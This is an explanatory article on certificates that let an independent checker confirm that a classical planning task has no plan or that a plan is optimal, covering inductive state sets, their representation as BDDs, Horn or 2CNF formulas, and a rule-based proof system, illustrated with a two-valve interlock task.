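# Unsolvability and Optimality Certificates in Classical Planning

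## Planning tasks, plans and checkable answers

Classical planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. For simplicity, it assumes that the program has a complete description of the starting situation, that every action has exactly one outcome, and that nothing else changes the world. Delivering parcels by truck can fit these assumptions, and so does Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a worker can push boxes around a walled grid but not pull them. A planner is a program that solves such problems from formal descriptions, without code written for each one.

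A planner may return a plan, report that no plan exists, or report that the plan it found has the lowest possible cost. Anyone can test a plan by following it. The other two answers are harder to trust because they depend on action sequences that the planner never prints. Some planners therefore also output a certificate, which is data that an independent program, the checker, can use to confirm the answer without relying on the planner.

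### The planning task

Most work on certificates uses the STRIPS formalism, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971. The definitions follow Eriksson's *Certifying Planning Systems* (2019), with action costs added. A STRIPS planning task consists of a finite set V of true/false variables, a finite set A of actions, an initial state I and a goal condition G.

A state is the set of variables that are true in it. Every subset of V is a state, so n variables give 2^n states. The goal condition G is also a set of variables, and a state s is a goal state if G ⊆ s. The variables outside G may take any value.

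Each action a has a precondition pre(a), add effects add(a) and delete effects del(a), all of them subsets of V, and a cost, here a non-negative integer. The action is applicable in s if pre(a) ⊆ s. Applying it produces the successor state

s[a] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Deletion comes before addition, so a variable that appears in both lists ends up true. Everything that neither list mentions stays as it was.

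A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to a goal state, with each action applicable in the state that the previous ones produce. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no other plan costs less. A state is reachable if some applicable sequence, possibly empty, leads to it from I. A task is unsolvable if it has no plan, or equivalently, if no goal state is reachable. Röger's *Towards Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* treats planning as asking whether there is a path from the initial state to a goal state in a directed graph whose vertices are states and whose edges are action applications. This is difficult because the graph is generally exponentially larger than the task description.

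Modellers usually write tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, whose core is STRIPS. A PDDL action is typically a template with parameters, such as close(?valve). Grounding replaces the parameters with every fitting combination of objects, so close(?valve) becomes the concrete actions close-A and close-B. The domain model is the formal description of which actions exist, when they apply and what they change.

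### A valve interlock

The running example is a small task with two valves, A and B, that must never be open together. An interlock enforces this by letting a valve open only when both are closed. A STRIPS precondition can only require variables to be true, so "valve B is closed" needs its own variable. The task therefore has four variables: openA, closedA, openB and closedB.

| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes | Cost |
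|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-A | closedA, closedB | openA | closedA | 1 |
| open-B | closedA, closedB | openB | closedB | 1 |
| close-A | openA | closedA | openA | 1 |
| close-B | openB | closedB | openB | 1 |

The initial state is {closedA, closedB} and the goal condition is {openA, openB}. A plan for this task would show how an accident could happen, so the designers hope the task is unsolvable. Problems in model checking, the field that verifies hardware and software designs, take the same form. Eriksson notes that planning looks for a path to a goal state, while model checking tries to confirm that no path leads to an error state.

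The valve task is small enough to check by hand. In the initial state, open-A and open-B are applicable. Applying open-A gives {openA, closedB}. Neither opening action is applicable there because closedA is false, and close-B is not applicable because it needs openB. Only close-A remains, and it leads back to the initial state. The same happens with valve B. Three states are reachable, and none contains both openA and openB, so the task is unsolvable.

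Four variables give 16 states, 13 of which are unreachable. Of these, only {openA, openB} is physically possible. The rest are meaningless by-products of the encoding, such as the empty state, in which neither valve is open or closed. Many planners instead use SAS+, a formalism whose variables each take one of several values, so each valve would have a single variable with the values open and closed. Translating SAS+ into STRIPS creates a true/false variable for each value, which introduces states that correspond to nothing in the original.

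The nonsense states still matter in proofs about the task. In the state {openA, closedA, closedB}, for example, valve A is both open and closed. Applying open-B there produces {openA, closedA, openB}, which is a goal state. Some states of the valve task therefore do lead to the forbidden condition, so the claim to prove is that no sequence of actions leads there from the initial state.

### What simulation can and cannot confirm

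If the goal were just {openB}, the sequence open-A, close-A, open-B would be a plan of cost 3. A verifier can confirm that it is a plan by starting from the initial state, checking each action's precondition before computing the successor state, and testing whether the last state contains openB. This takes time polynomial in the length of the plan and the size of the task, so a plan serves as its own certificate.

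Two programs routinely validate plans. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) was first built for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. It reads PDDL, including features well beyond STRIPS such as actions with durations and continuously changing quantities, and suggests repairs when a plan fails. *INVAL*, by Patrik Haslum, is less capable and slower by design, because it is meant to implement the PDDL definitions as plainly as possible. Agreement between the two programs is some reassurance, while a disagreement points to a bug in one of them or an ambiguity in PDDL. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) built a validator with a machine-checked proof of its correctness.

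For the goal {openB}, however, the three-action plan is not optimal, because open-B alone reaches the goal at cost 1. Simulating the longer plan does not reveal this. Proving that 1 is the minimum requires a different kind of argument. Every action costs 1, so only the empty sequence costs less, and it fails because the initial state does not contain openB. This argument is short because it has to rule out only one sequence. If the best known plan costs 40, proving it optimal means ruling out every sequence of cost 39 or less. Proving that no plan exists means ruling out every sequence of any length.

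Claims of optimality and unsolvability are closely related, because "no cheaper solution exists" means that the task is unsolvable under a tighter budget. *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2020) gives a commercial example of why someone might want evidence for such claims. An internet provider wants to build 5G antenna towers, and its supplier says it needs at least a certain number, citing a software tool that reports "unsolvable" for any smaller number. The supplier has an interest in this claim, and the provider can either trust the tool's result or demand some guarantee.

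### How hard the question is

Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. "Complete" means that plan existence is in this class and that every other problem in the class can be translated efficiently into it.

The problem is in PSPACE. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has at most 2^n − 1 actions. A procedure that guesses the actions one by one needs to remember only the current state and an n-bit counter, and by Savitch's theorem the guessing can be eliminated with only a polynomial increase in memory.

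A plan's length can be exponential in the size of its task. For example, a task can model a 20-bit counter with two variables per bit, one for "set" and one for "clear", and one action per bit. Each action sets its bit and clears all lower bits, and it applies only when its bit is clear and all lower bits are set. In every reachable state at most one action applies, and it adds one to the counter. The task has 40 variables and 20 actions, and its only plan from all clear to all set has 1,048,575 steps. A validator would still check such a plan in time polynomial in its length, but not in the size of the task.

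Certificates of unsolvability almost certainly cannot always be short either. If every unsolvable task had a certificate that was polynomial in the size of the task description and checkable in polynomial time, then NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short and quickly checkable evidence, would equal PSPACE, which hardly any complexity theorist believes. The practical question is whether the certificate's size can stay in proportion to the work the planner has already done.

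### Certifying algorithms

The general idea is older than its use in planning. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that produces, for an input x, an output y and a certificate w, an easily checked proof that y is correct for x. A checker receives x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is correct. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began to treat this as a design principle after a bug turned up in the planarity test of LEDA, their algorithm library.

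Their introductory example is testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices can be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins different colours. An ordinary program answers yes or no. A certifying program also returns the colouring if the answer is yes, or a cycle with an odd number of edges, which cannot be coloured this way, if the answer is no. The user has to understand why an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring, but does not have to know that every non-bipartite graph contains such a cycle or how the program found this one.

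The approach falls between testing, which covers the inputs that someone thought to try, and formal verification of the program, which covers all inputs but is very laborious for a large, heavily optimised system. A certifying program's output is checked each time it runs. The program may still contain bugs, but if one surfaces on some input, the checker rejects the output. A rejection does not show that the answer was wrong, since the fault may lie in the certificate alone, but it leaves the user with no reason to rely on the answer.

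For unsolvable planning tasks, Eriksson works with five requirements:

- Soundness: if a valid certificate exists for a task, the task is unsolvable.
- Completeness: every unsolvable task has a certificate.
- Efficient generation: writing the certificate adds at most a polynomial overhead to the planner's work.
- Efficient verification: the checker's running time is at most polynomial in the size of the certificate.
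- Generality: a wide range of planners, using different methods, can produce certificates of the same kind.

The requirements also apply to optimality certificates if "unsolvable" is replaced by "has no plan cheaper than the stated bound". Someone who receives an accepted certificate relies only on soundness, much as the user of the graph program relies only on the argument about odd cycles. The other four requirements affect whether planners will produce certificates in practice, and they tend to conflict. For example, a format general enough for many planners may burden each of them more than a format designed for that planner would. Efficient verification is defined relative to the size of the certificate, which may be huge, so checking can still be slow. Efficient generation limits that size, because a planner with only polynomial overhead can write a certificate at most polynomial in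 its own running time.

### The example of SAT solvers

Planning researchers had a working model in the neighbouring field of SAT solving. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a propositional formula, usually a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. A satisfying assignment is itself evidence that the formula is satisfiable, but showing that no such assignment exists requires a proof. The oldest kind of proof uses a single rule, resolution, which derives "P or Q" from "P or x" and "Q or not x". For example, given the clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y", resolving the first two on x gives "y", and resolving that with "not y" gives a clause with no conditions. No assignment satisfies this empty clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

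Resolution proofs are easy to check, but they become enormous, and producing them often requires major changes to a solver. Later formats moved work from the solver to the checker. Modern solvers learn new clauses as they run, and in the RUP format they log little more than those clauses. To check a learned clause, the checker assumes it is false, then repeatedly looks for other clauses that can be satisfied in only one remaining way and makes those choices. If this leads to a contradiction, the learned clause follows from the earlier ones. The solver needs few changes and the file is generally much smaller, but checking takes more computation relative to the file's size.

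According to Eriksson, the SAT competition introduced proofs of unsatisfiability in an experimental track in 2005. It switched to the RUP format in 2007 because resolution proofs were so large, and settled on a successor format, DRAT, in 2014. From 2016 the organisers required these proofs in every track.

Planners cannot simply reuse a SAT solver's unsatisfiability proof to show that a planning task is unsolvable. A SAT-based planner typically encodes whether a plan of at most k steps exists, so a proof that the formula has no solution rules out only plans of up to k steps. Ruling out every plan this way alone could require k to reach 2^n − 1 for a task with n binary variables.

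### The 2016 Unsolvability competition

For a long time, planning researchers had little reason to worry about tasks without plans. Almost all tasks in the planning competitions up to 2014 had plans, and the few exceptions were included by accident. In *Unplannability IPC Track*, Muise and Lipovetzky (2015) proposed a separate track for tasks without plans, citing the corresponding track for SAT solvers as a precedent. The Unsolvability International Planning Competition ran in April and May 2016. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task, and printed "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown".

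No one could check a planner's claim that a task was unsolvable, so the competition organisers relied on deterrence. They included solvable tasks, awarded points only for correctly identifying unsolvable ones, and disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it called a solvable task unsolvable. This discourages guessing, but it catches an error only when somebody already knows that the task has a plan. The rule does not help outside a competition, where users run a planner because nobody knows whether the task is solvable.

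The entrants used quite different methods. Haslum's entry, described in *Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence* (2016), repeatedly solves a relaxed, easier version of the task, tightening it each time. If the relaxed task has no plan, neither does the original. Pommerening and Seipp ran a breadth-first search that discards every state matching an entry in a precomputed collection of dead ends. Balyo and Suda ran a plain depth-first search for a limited time, then switched to an algorithm from hardware model checking. Aidos was the most successful entry. All three of its variants proved more tasks unsolvable than any other competitor, according to *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020), the release page for its code. A bug in any of these programs could make it discard a state that lies on a plan and wrongly report "unsolvable", and this output would look the same as a correct one.

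Certificates need to be general because planners use a variety of methods. In 2017 Röger counted only one system that could certify its negative answers, by Marcel Steinmetz and Jörg Hoffmann, and its certificates worked only for its own method. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) proposes a kind of certificate that many planners could share. It describes a set of states that contains the initial state, contains no goal state, and is inductive, meaning that no action leads out of it.

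## Proving that no plan exists with an inductive set of states

A natural way to prove a task unsolvable is to work backward from its dead ends. No plan can pass through a non-goal state in which no action applies. The same holds for any non-goal state whose successors are all of this kind, and so on back to the initial state. This argument fails when actions can reverse each other. In the valve task, closing a valve undoes opening it, so every reachable state has a successor and there is no dead end to start from.

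The certificate of Eriksson, Röger and Helmert avoids this by treating a whole set of states at once. For a set S and an action a, let S[a] be the set of successors s[a] of the states s in S in which a is applicable. S is inductive if S[a] ⊆ S for every action a. Their paper *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* illustrates this with a Sokoban puzzle whose box stands against an outer wall. The worker can push the box along the wall but never away from it, so the states with the box against that wall form an inductive set. If the box's target square is elsewhere, the puzzle has no solution.

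An inductive certificate for a task is a set S of states with three properties:

- S contains the initial state I.
- S contains no goal state.
- S is inductive.

Model checkers had already produced certificates of this kind. Eriksson cites one that Conchon, Mebsout and Zaïdi extended in 2015 to output a formula that is true in the initial state, stays true under every transition and is false in every error state.

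### Soundness and completeness

To prove soundness, suppose S is a certificate for a task that has a plan, and the plan visits the states s₀ = I, s₁, …, sₖ. S contains s₀ because it contains I. If S contains sᵢ, it also contains sᵢ₊₁, because S is inductive. By induction, S contains sₖ. But sₖ is a goal state and S contains no goal states, so the plan cannot exist.

This proof method is complete because every unsolvable task has an inductive set that contains I and no goal state, namely the set R of all its reachable states. R contains I because the empty sequence leads there. It contains no goal state, since otherwise the task would have a plan. It is inductive because if some sequence of actions leads to s and a is applicable in s, the same sequence followed by a leads to s[a], so s[a] is also in R.

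R is the smallest certificate, because an inductive set that contains I must contain every state reachable from I. The largest is the set of all states from which no goal state can be reached. In the valve task, R has 3 states and the largest certificate has 10. The union and the intersection of two certificates are also certificates.

This freedom makes certificates much easier to check. Eriksson notes that confirming that a given set is exactly R would generally mean repeating the search, which can take exponentially more steps than the set's description has symbols. Checking the three properties requires no search. For example, the 20-bit counter has no plan if the goal requires the lowest bit to be both set and clear. All 1,048,576 counter values are reachable, but the single condition "the lowest bit is not both set and clear" describes a certificate. The initial state satisfies it,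 every goal state violates it, and each of the 20 actions either sets the lowest bit and deletes its "clear" variable or does the reverse. The set described by this condition contains three quarters of all 2^40 states, far more than R.

The proof also works backwards from the goal. *Certified Unsolvability for SAT Planning with Property Directed Reachability* (Eriksson and Helmert, 2020) uses a set that contains every goal state but not the initial state, and no action leads into this set from outside. The complement of such a set is an inductive certificate.

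### Writing the set down

An inductive set can contain exponentially many states, so a list of them is rarely a practical certificate. Eriksson and colleagues instead describe the set with a logical formula φ over the task's variables, which represents all states that satisfy it. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". In the valve task, openA ∧ ¬openB represents four states, because closedA and closedB can each be true or false.

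Unrestricted formulas would keep many certificates short but make them hard to check, because even deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete. The certificates therefore use restricted types of formulas for which the necessary tests take polynomial time.

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a set of states as a graph. Each inner node stands for a variable and has one outgoing edge for "true" and one for "false". Following the edges that match a state leads to a final node, which is "true" if the state belongs to the set and "false" otherwise. Every path visits the variables in the same order, and the diagram has no redundant or duplicate nodes. Each set therefore has exactly one BDD for a given order, and the empty set is immediately recognisable because its BDD is just the final node "false".

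The other two forms are lists of clauses, like the formulas given to SAT solvers, but with a limit on the literals in each clause. A literal is a variable or its negation. Each clause has at most one literal without a negation in a Horn formula, and at most two literals in a 2CNF formula.

Satisfiability is easy to decide for both Horn and 2CNF formulas. For a Horn formula, an algorithm repeatedly finds a clause that consists of a single unnegated variable, sets that variable to true and simplifies the other clauses. If a clause has no literals left, the formula is unsatisfiable. Otherwise, setting the remaining variables to false satisfies it. In a 2CNF formula, each clause x ∨ y is equivalent to two implications, "if not x then y" and "if not y then x". The formula is unsatisfiable exactly if, for some variable, chains of these implications lead from the variable to its negation and back.

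Which of the three forms is best depends on the set of states. Any set has a BDD, but a ∨ b has no equivalent Horn formula and a ∨ b ∨ c has no equivalent 2CNF formula. With n variables, the states in which an odd number of them are true have a BDD with 2n + 1 nodes, whereas any list of clauses for these states is exponentially long. A list of pairs of variables that are never true together is both a Horn formula and a 2CNF formula, but its BDD can be huge.

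### One entailment test per action

A formula entails another (⊨) if every assignment that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Given a formula φ that represents the set S, the checker confirms that S contains the initial state by evaluating φ in that state. It confirms that S contains no goal state by testing whether φ entails the clause that is true when at least one goal variable is false.

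The test for inductivity needs to refer to two states at once. Eriksson and colleagues add a copy v′ of each variable v, so that v describes the state before an action and v′ the state after it. For each action a, the checker builds a transition formula τₐ, which is the conjunction of:

- v for every v in pre(a),
- v′ for every v in add(a),
- ¬v′ for every v that is in del(a) but not in add(a),
- v ↔ v′ ("v and v′ have the same value") for every v in neither list.

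The assignments that satisfy φ ∧ τₐ are then exactly the pairs of a state in S and its successor under a. Let φ′ be the formula φ with every variable replaced by its copy. The inclusion S[a] ⊆ S holds exactly if

φ ∧ τₐ ⊨ φ′.

If φ is a Horn formula, then so is φ ∧ τₐ, and the same is true of 2CNF. This is because v ↔ v′ is equivalent to the two clauses ¬v ∨ v′ and v ∨ ¬v′, each with two literals, exactly one of them positive, and the other parts of τₐ are single literals. The checker can test the clauses of φ′ one at a time by adding the negation of each clause, which is a conjunction of single literals, to φ ∧ τₐ and checking that the result is unsatisfiable. The number of satisfiability tests is therefore the number of actions times the number of clauses.

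If φ is a BDD, the checker builds the BDD for φ ∧ τₐ ∧ ¬φ′ and tests whether it represents the empty set. This takes polynomial time if each copy v′ directly follows v in the variable order, which keeps the BDDs for v ↔ v′ small. Eriksson later simplified the test so that only the variables an action changes need copies and the equivalences v ↔ v′ are no longer needed.

### The valve task in twelve checks

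For the valve task, the following formula describes a certificate:

φ = (¬openA ∨ ¬openB) ∧ (¬openA ∨ ¬closedA) ∧ (¬openB ∨ ¬closedB)

The interlock clause, ¬openA ∨ ¬openB, excludes states in which both valves are open. The A clause excludes states in which valve A is both open and closed, and the B clause does the same for valve B. The formula is both Horn and 2CNF. Its BDD has five inner nodes under the variable order openA, closedA, openB, closedB.

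It describes 8 of the 16 states. If neither valve is open, closedA and closedB can each be true or false, which gives four states. If only valve A is open, closedA must be false and closedB can be either, which gives two states. The case where only valve B is open gives two more. Three of the eight states are reachable. The other five are the empty state and the four states in which exactly one variable is true, and none of these corresponds to a real situation.

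In the initial state, openA and openB are both false, so all three clauses hold. Every goal state violates the interlock clause. That leaves inductivity, which takes 4 × 3 = 12 checks, one for each action and each clause of φ′:

| Action | ¬openA′ ∨ ¬openB′ | ¬openA′ ∨ ¬closedA′ | ¬openB′ ∨ ¬closedB′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-A | Holds: closedB was true, so openB was false by the B clause, and it stays false | Holds: open-A deletes closedA | Holds: open-A changes neither variable |
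| open-B | Holds: closedA was true, so openA was false by the A clause, and it stays false | Holds: open-B changes neither variable | Holds: open-B deletes closedB |
| close-A | Holds: close-A deletes openA | Holds: close-A deletes openA | Holds: close-A changes neither variable |
| close-B | Holds: close-B deletes openB | Holds: close-B changes neither variable | Holds: close-B deletes openB |

A program reaches the same results mechanically. For open-A and the interlock clause, it starts from

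φ ∧ closedA ∧ closedB ∧ openA′ ∧ ¬closedA′ ∧ (openB ↔ openB′) ∧ (closedB ↔ closedB′)

and adds the negated clause, openA′ ∧ openB′. From openB′ it derives openB. The precondition supplies closedB, and the B clause forbids openB and closedB together. The formula is unsatisfiable, so the check succeeds.

The interlock clause expresses everything the designers care about, but it is not a certificate by itself because it also admits the state {openA, closedA, closedB}, in which A is both open and closed and from which open-B reaches the goal. The A and B clauses exclude such states and so make the set inductive. The planner has to find these additional clauses, while the checker only has to confirm that the resulting set has the three properties.

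### Certificates made of several sets

Some certificates are too large as a single formula but can be described compactly as a union or intersection of several sets. Eriksson and colleagues call a family of sets a disjunctive certificate if its union is an inductive certificate, and a conjunctive certificate if its intersection is one. With these definitions alone, the checker would still have to work with the full union or intersection. Eriksson and colleagues therefore add a number r that limits how many sets the checker must consider together.

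A family of state sets is an r-disjunctive certificate if one of its sets contains the initial state, none contains a goal state, and for each set T in the family and each action a, T[a] is contained in the union of at most r sets of the family. The union of the whole family is then inductive, because each state in it lies in some T, and its successors under any action a lie in the sets that cover T[a].

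For example, the three reachable states of the valve task, each in its own set, form a 1-disjunctive certificate, since applying an action to a state leads to only one state. The family can also mix single states with larger sets. In another Sokoban puzzle, the box starts between two rows, neither of which contains the target square, and it can never leave a row once the worker pushes it there. The certificate consists of one inductive set for each row and a single-state set for each position the worker can reach before moving the box. A planner that explores only the states before the first push and recognises that the rest are unsolvable can output exactly this family.

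An r-conjunctive certificate is a family of sets of states whose intersection is inductive. Every set in the family contains the initial state, and some group of at most r sets has no goal state in common. For each set T in the family and each action a, some group of at most r sets has an intersection that a maps into T. A state in the intersection of the whole family lies in all of these groups' intersections, so its successors lie in every T and therefore in the intersection of the whole family.

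The three clauses of the valve formula form such a certificate if each clause is treated as a separate set. The interlock clause alone excludes all goal states. The table shows that no check needs more than one clause besides the action's definition, so the certificate is 1-conjunctive. A BDD for each clause needs only two inner nodes.

The limit r must be fixed because the checker may have to try every combination of up to r sets, and with m sets the number of combinations grows like m^r. For Horn and 2CNF formulas, conjunctive certificates offer no advantage, since the checker can merge the lists of clauses. Disjunctive certificates do help, because neither form can generally express a union. The 2017 paper showed how to check disjunctive certificates in these forms only for r = 1. Eriksson extended this to any fixed r by multiplying out the few formulas on the right-hand side of each test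 into one list of clauses.

### How long a certificate can get

Completeness guarantees that every unsolvable task has a certificate, but it doesn't limit the certificate's length. A BDD over n variables has at most 2^n − 1 inner nodes, so a certificate of at most exponential length always exists. Unless NP equals PSPACE, no polynomial bounds the certificate length for all unsolvable tasks.

This follows from the PSPACE-completeness of plan existence, as it does for any certificates that a checker can verify in polynomial time. Unsolvability is equally hard to decide, because a procedure with polynomial memory can reverse its answer. The argument uses only the fact that inductive sets can be checked quickly, so the limit applies equally to BDDs, Horn formulas, 2CNF formulas and families with a fixed r.

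Simple-looking dependencies between variables do not rule out this worst case. Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw proved that plan existence remains PSPACE-complete even for tasks with an acyclic causal graph, where the dependencies between variables never form a cycle. This is a worst-case result, though, and a task with a vast number of reachable states can still have a tiny certificate, as in the counter example.

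### One set for the whole argument

In *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018) criticise their own certificates as monolithic. A certificate has little or no internal structure, so when a checker rejects one, it is hard to find a reason small enough for a person to understand and trace back to a bug in the planner.

They consider the lack of compositionality the more serious problem. Planners often use several heuristics to detect states from which the goal is unreachable. The merge-and-shrink heuristic, which works on a simplified version of the state space, yields certificates in the form of BDDs. The h² heuristic, which computes which pairs of variables can be true together, requires Horn or 2CNF formulas. A search that uses either heuristic can produce a certificate, but a search that uses both cannot, because all sets in a family must share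 the same representation. Converting one form into the other may increase its size exponentially or be impossible. Even two merge-and-shrink heuristics cannot be combined if their BDDs use different variable orders.

When a planner combines several techniques, each gives only part of the reason why the task is unsolvable, and it is not obvious how to merge those parts into one inductive set. Eriksson considers this a deeper difficulty than the choice of representation. The 2018 paper therefore replaces the single set with a proof that uses fixed rules to show, step by step, which states cannot be part of any plan.

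## Proofs built from rules about dead states

A state is dead if no plan passes through it, and a set of states is dead if all its states are dead. Either no sequence of actions leads to a dead state from the initial state, or none leads from it to a goal state. If both sequences existed, joining them would give a plan that passes through the state.

A state that only wasteful plans pass through is not dead. If the valve task had the goal {openB}, the wasteful plan open-A, close-A, open-B would pass through {openA, closedB}. The nonsense state {openA, closedA, closedB} would be dead because no sequence of actions reaches it from the initial state, even though open-B leads from it directly to a goal state. With the original goal {openA, openB}, the task has no plan, so all 16 states are dead.

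Every plan starts in the initial state and ends in a goal state, so a task is unsolvable if its initial state is dead or if all its goal states are dead. This argument requires a definition of dead states that counts the initial state as part of the plan. The formula in Eriksson's thesis numbers a plan's states from 1, which leaves out the initial state. The initial state would then count as dead in a solvable task whose plans never return to it. Nicodemus (2026) corrects this in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* by numbering from 0.

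Deciding whether a given state is dead is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself. Some cases are easy, such as a non-goal state in which no action applies or a non-initial state that no action produces. A proof in the system of Eriksson and colleagues starts from facts that are easy to check and derives larger and larger dead sets until one of them contains the initial state or every goal state.

### The eleven rules

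S[A] is the set of all successors of states in S under any action, and [A]S is the set of all predecessors, the states from which a single action leads into S. Sᶜ is the complement of S, and Goals is the set of all goal states. The table gives the rules as numbered in the 2018 paper, with the names from Eriksson's thesis in brackets.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D1 (ED) | ∅ is dead | The empty set is dead. |
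| D2 (UD) | If S and S′ are dead, then S ∪ S′ is dead | The union of two dead sets is dead. |
| D3 (SD) | If S ⊆ S′ and S′ is dead, then S is dead | Every subset of a dead set is dead. |
| D4 (CI) | If {I} is dead, then the task is unsolvable | A dead initial state rules out every plan. |
| D5 (CG) | If Goals is dead, then the task is unsolvable | So does a dead set of goal states. |
| D6 (PG) | If S[A] ⊆ S ∪ S′, S′ is dead and S ∩ Goals is dead, then S is dead | If actions lead out of S only into dead states, and the goal states in S are dead, then S is dead. |
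| D7 (PI) | If S[A] ⊆ S ∪ S′, S′ is dead and {I} ⊆ S, then Sᶜ is dead | If actions lead out of S only into dead states, and S contains the initial state, then everything outside S is dead. |
| D8 (RG) | If [A]S ⊆ S ∪ S′, S′ is dead and Sᶜ ∩ Goals is dead, then Sᶜ is dead | If actions lead into S only from dead states, and the goal states outside S are dead, then everything outside S is dead. |
| D9 (RI) | If [A]S ⊆ S ∪ S′, S′ is dead and {I} ⊆ Sᶜ, then S is dead | If actions lead into S only from dead states, and the initial state is outside S, then S is dead. |
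| D10 (RP) | If [A]S ⊆ S′, then (S′)ᶜ[A] ⊆ Sᶜ | If all predecessors of S are in S′, then no action leads from outside S′ into S. |
| D11 (PR) | If S[A] ⊆ S′, then [A](S′)ᶜ ⊆ Sᶜ | If all successors of S are in S′, then every predecessor of a state outside S′ is outside S. |

D6 is the central rule. To see why it holds, suppose its three premises are true but some plan passes through a state in S. The plan's next state is in S or S′. It cannot be in S′, because S′ is dead and no state on a plan is dead, so it is in S. By the same reasoning, every later state is in S, including the last. The last state is a goal state, so it belongs to S ∩ Goals. But that set is also dead, so no such plan exists.

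D6 is less strict than an inductive certificate. It allows actions to lead out of S into states already proved dead, and it allows S to contain goal states if these are dead. When S′ = ∅ and S contains no goal states, S is an inductive set of the kind described in the previous section.

D7 uses the same reasoning from the start of a plan. Every plan begins in S, because S contains the initial state, and stays in S, because any action leading out of S reaches a dead state. No plan therefore passes through a state outside S.

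D8 and D9 work backward along a plan. If a plan passes through a state in S, the state before it is in S or S′. The states in S′ are dead, so the earlier state must be in S. Repeating this step shows that the initial state is in S too. In D9, the initial state is outside S, so no plan passes through S and every state in S is dead. In D8, all goal states outside S are dead, so every plan ends in S. By the same backward argument, the whole plan lies in S, so every state outside S is dead.

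D10 and D11 convert between statements about successors and statements about predecessors. Eriksson uses this conversion to derive D8 from D6. Suppose the premises of D8 hold, and let U be the set of states in neither S nor S′. By D10, no action leads from U into S, so every successor of a state in U is in U or S′. By the premises, S′ is dead, and so are all goal states outside S, including those in U. By D6, U is dead. Every state outside S is in U or S′, so all of them are dead.

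### Lines to test and lines to look up

The rules hold for every planning task, so they cannot show by themselves that a particular one is unsolvable. Facts about the task enter a proof as basic statements, which the checker tests using the task's actions, initial state and goal. The 2018 paper allows five forms:

| Statement | What it claims |
|---|---|
| B1: L ⊆ L′ | One set contains another. |
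| B2: X ⊆ X′ ∪ X″ | Two sets together contain a third. |
| B3: L ∩ Goals ⊆ L′ | The goal states in L are all in L′. |
| B4: X[A] ⊆ X ∪ L | Every action that leads out of X leads into L. |
| B5: [A]X ⊆ X ∪ L | Every action that leads into X from outside starts in L. |

X, X′ and X″ stand for sets that the planner describes in the certificate, each as a BDD, a Horn formula, a 2CNF formula or an explicit list of states. L and L′ can also be ∅, {I}, Goals or the complement of any of these sets.

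No basic statement has the form "S is dead", because testing it directly could be as hard as solving the task. The checker can test all five forms with slightly adjusted versions of the entailment tests for inductive certificates. For example, if L in B4 is the complement of a set Y, the checker tests whether every successor that lies in Y also lies in X.

The remaining lines of a proof apply rules. For each one, the checker tests whether the premises appear earlier in the proof and match the rule's pattern, and whether the conclusion is the one the rule produces. It does not examine the sets themselves. The match must be literal. In Eriksson's example, a step needs the premise "S₄ ∩ S₆ is dead", but the proof contains only "S₆ ∩ S₄ is dead". The checker rejects the step, although the two sets are the same.

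This strictness means that the planner has to write its statements in exactly the form the rules expect, but the checker never has to work out whether two complicated expressions describe the same set. The checker needs real computation only for basic statements, whose limited forms guarantee that each test takes polynomial time.

### The valve proof in eight lines

Let S be the set from the previous section, whose formula combines the interlock clause, the A clause and the B clause. The following proof shows that the valve task is unsolvable:

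| Line | Statement | Meaning | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ is dead | The empty set is dead | D1 |
| 2 | S ∩ Goals ⊆ ∅ | S contains no goal state | B3 |
| 3 | S ∩ Goals is dead | So the goal states in S are dead | D3 with lines 2 and 1 |
| 4 | S[A] ⊆ S ∪ ∅ | No action leaves S | B4 |
| 5 | S is dead | So S is dead | D6 with lines 4, 1 and 3 |
| 6 | {I} ⊆ S | The initial state is in S | B1 |
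| 7 | {I} is dead | So the initial state is dead | D3 with lines 6 and 5 |
| 8 | The task is unsolvable | So there is no plan | D4 with line 7 |

Only lines 2, 4 and 6 depend on the valves. They are the three properties of an inductive certificate, and line 4 accounts for the twelve checks. The other five lines would be the same for any inductive certificate. Line 3 is needed even though line 2 already rules out goal states in S, because D6 requires a statement that S ∩ Goals is dead. Line 4 ends in "∪ ∅" because the pattern of D6 contains a union.

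Eriksson and colleagues show a proof of this kind in the second part of their 2020 tutorial. It takes 16 lines in the file format of Helve, the C++ program that checks such proofs. Eight lines define sets of states and actions, and the other eight contain the statements. Each set and statement has a number, and a rule application lists the numbers of its premises.

The same task also has a backward proof. Let Z be the complement of S, so Z contains the eight states that violate at least one of the three clauses. No action leads into Z from outside, and the initial state is outside Z, so Z is dead by D9. Z contains every goal state, so all goal states are dead by D3, and the task is unsolvable by D5. S can be represented by a Horn formula or a 2CNF formula. Z has no Horn formula, so this proof needs another representation, such as a 2CNF formula or a BDD.

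### Joining separate arguments

The eight-line proof still relies on a single inductive set, so it gains little over the certificate it came from. The rules help more when one part of a proof uses a set that another part has shown to be dead.

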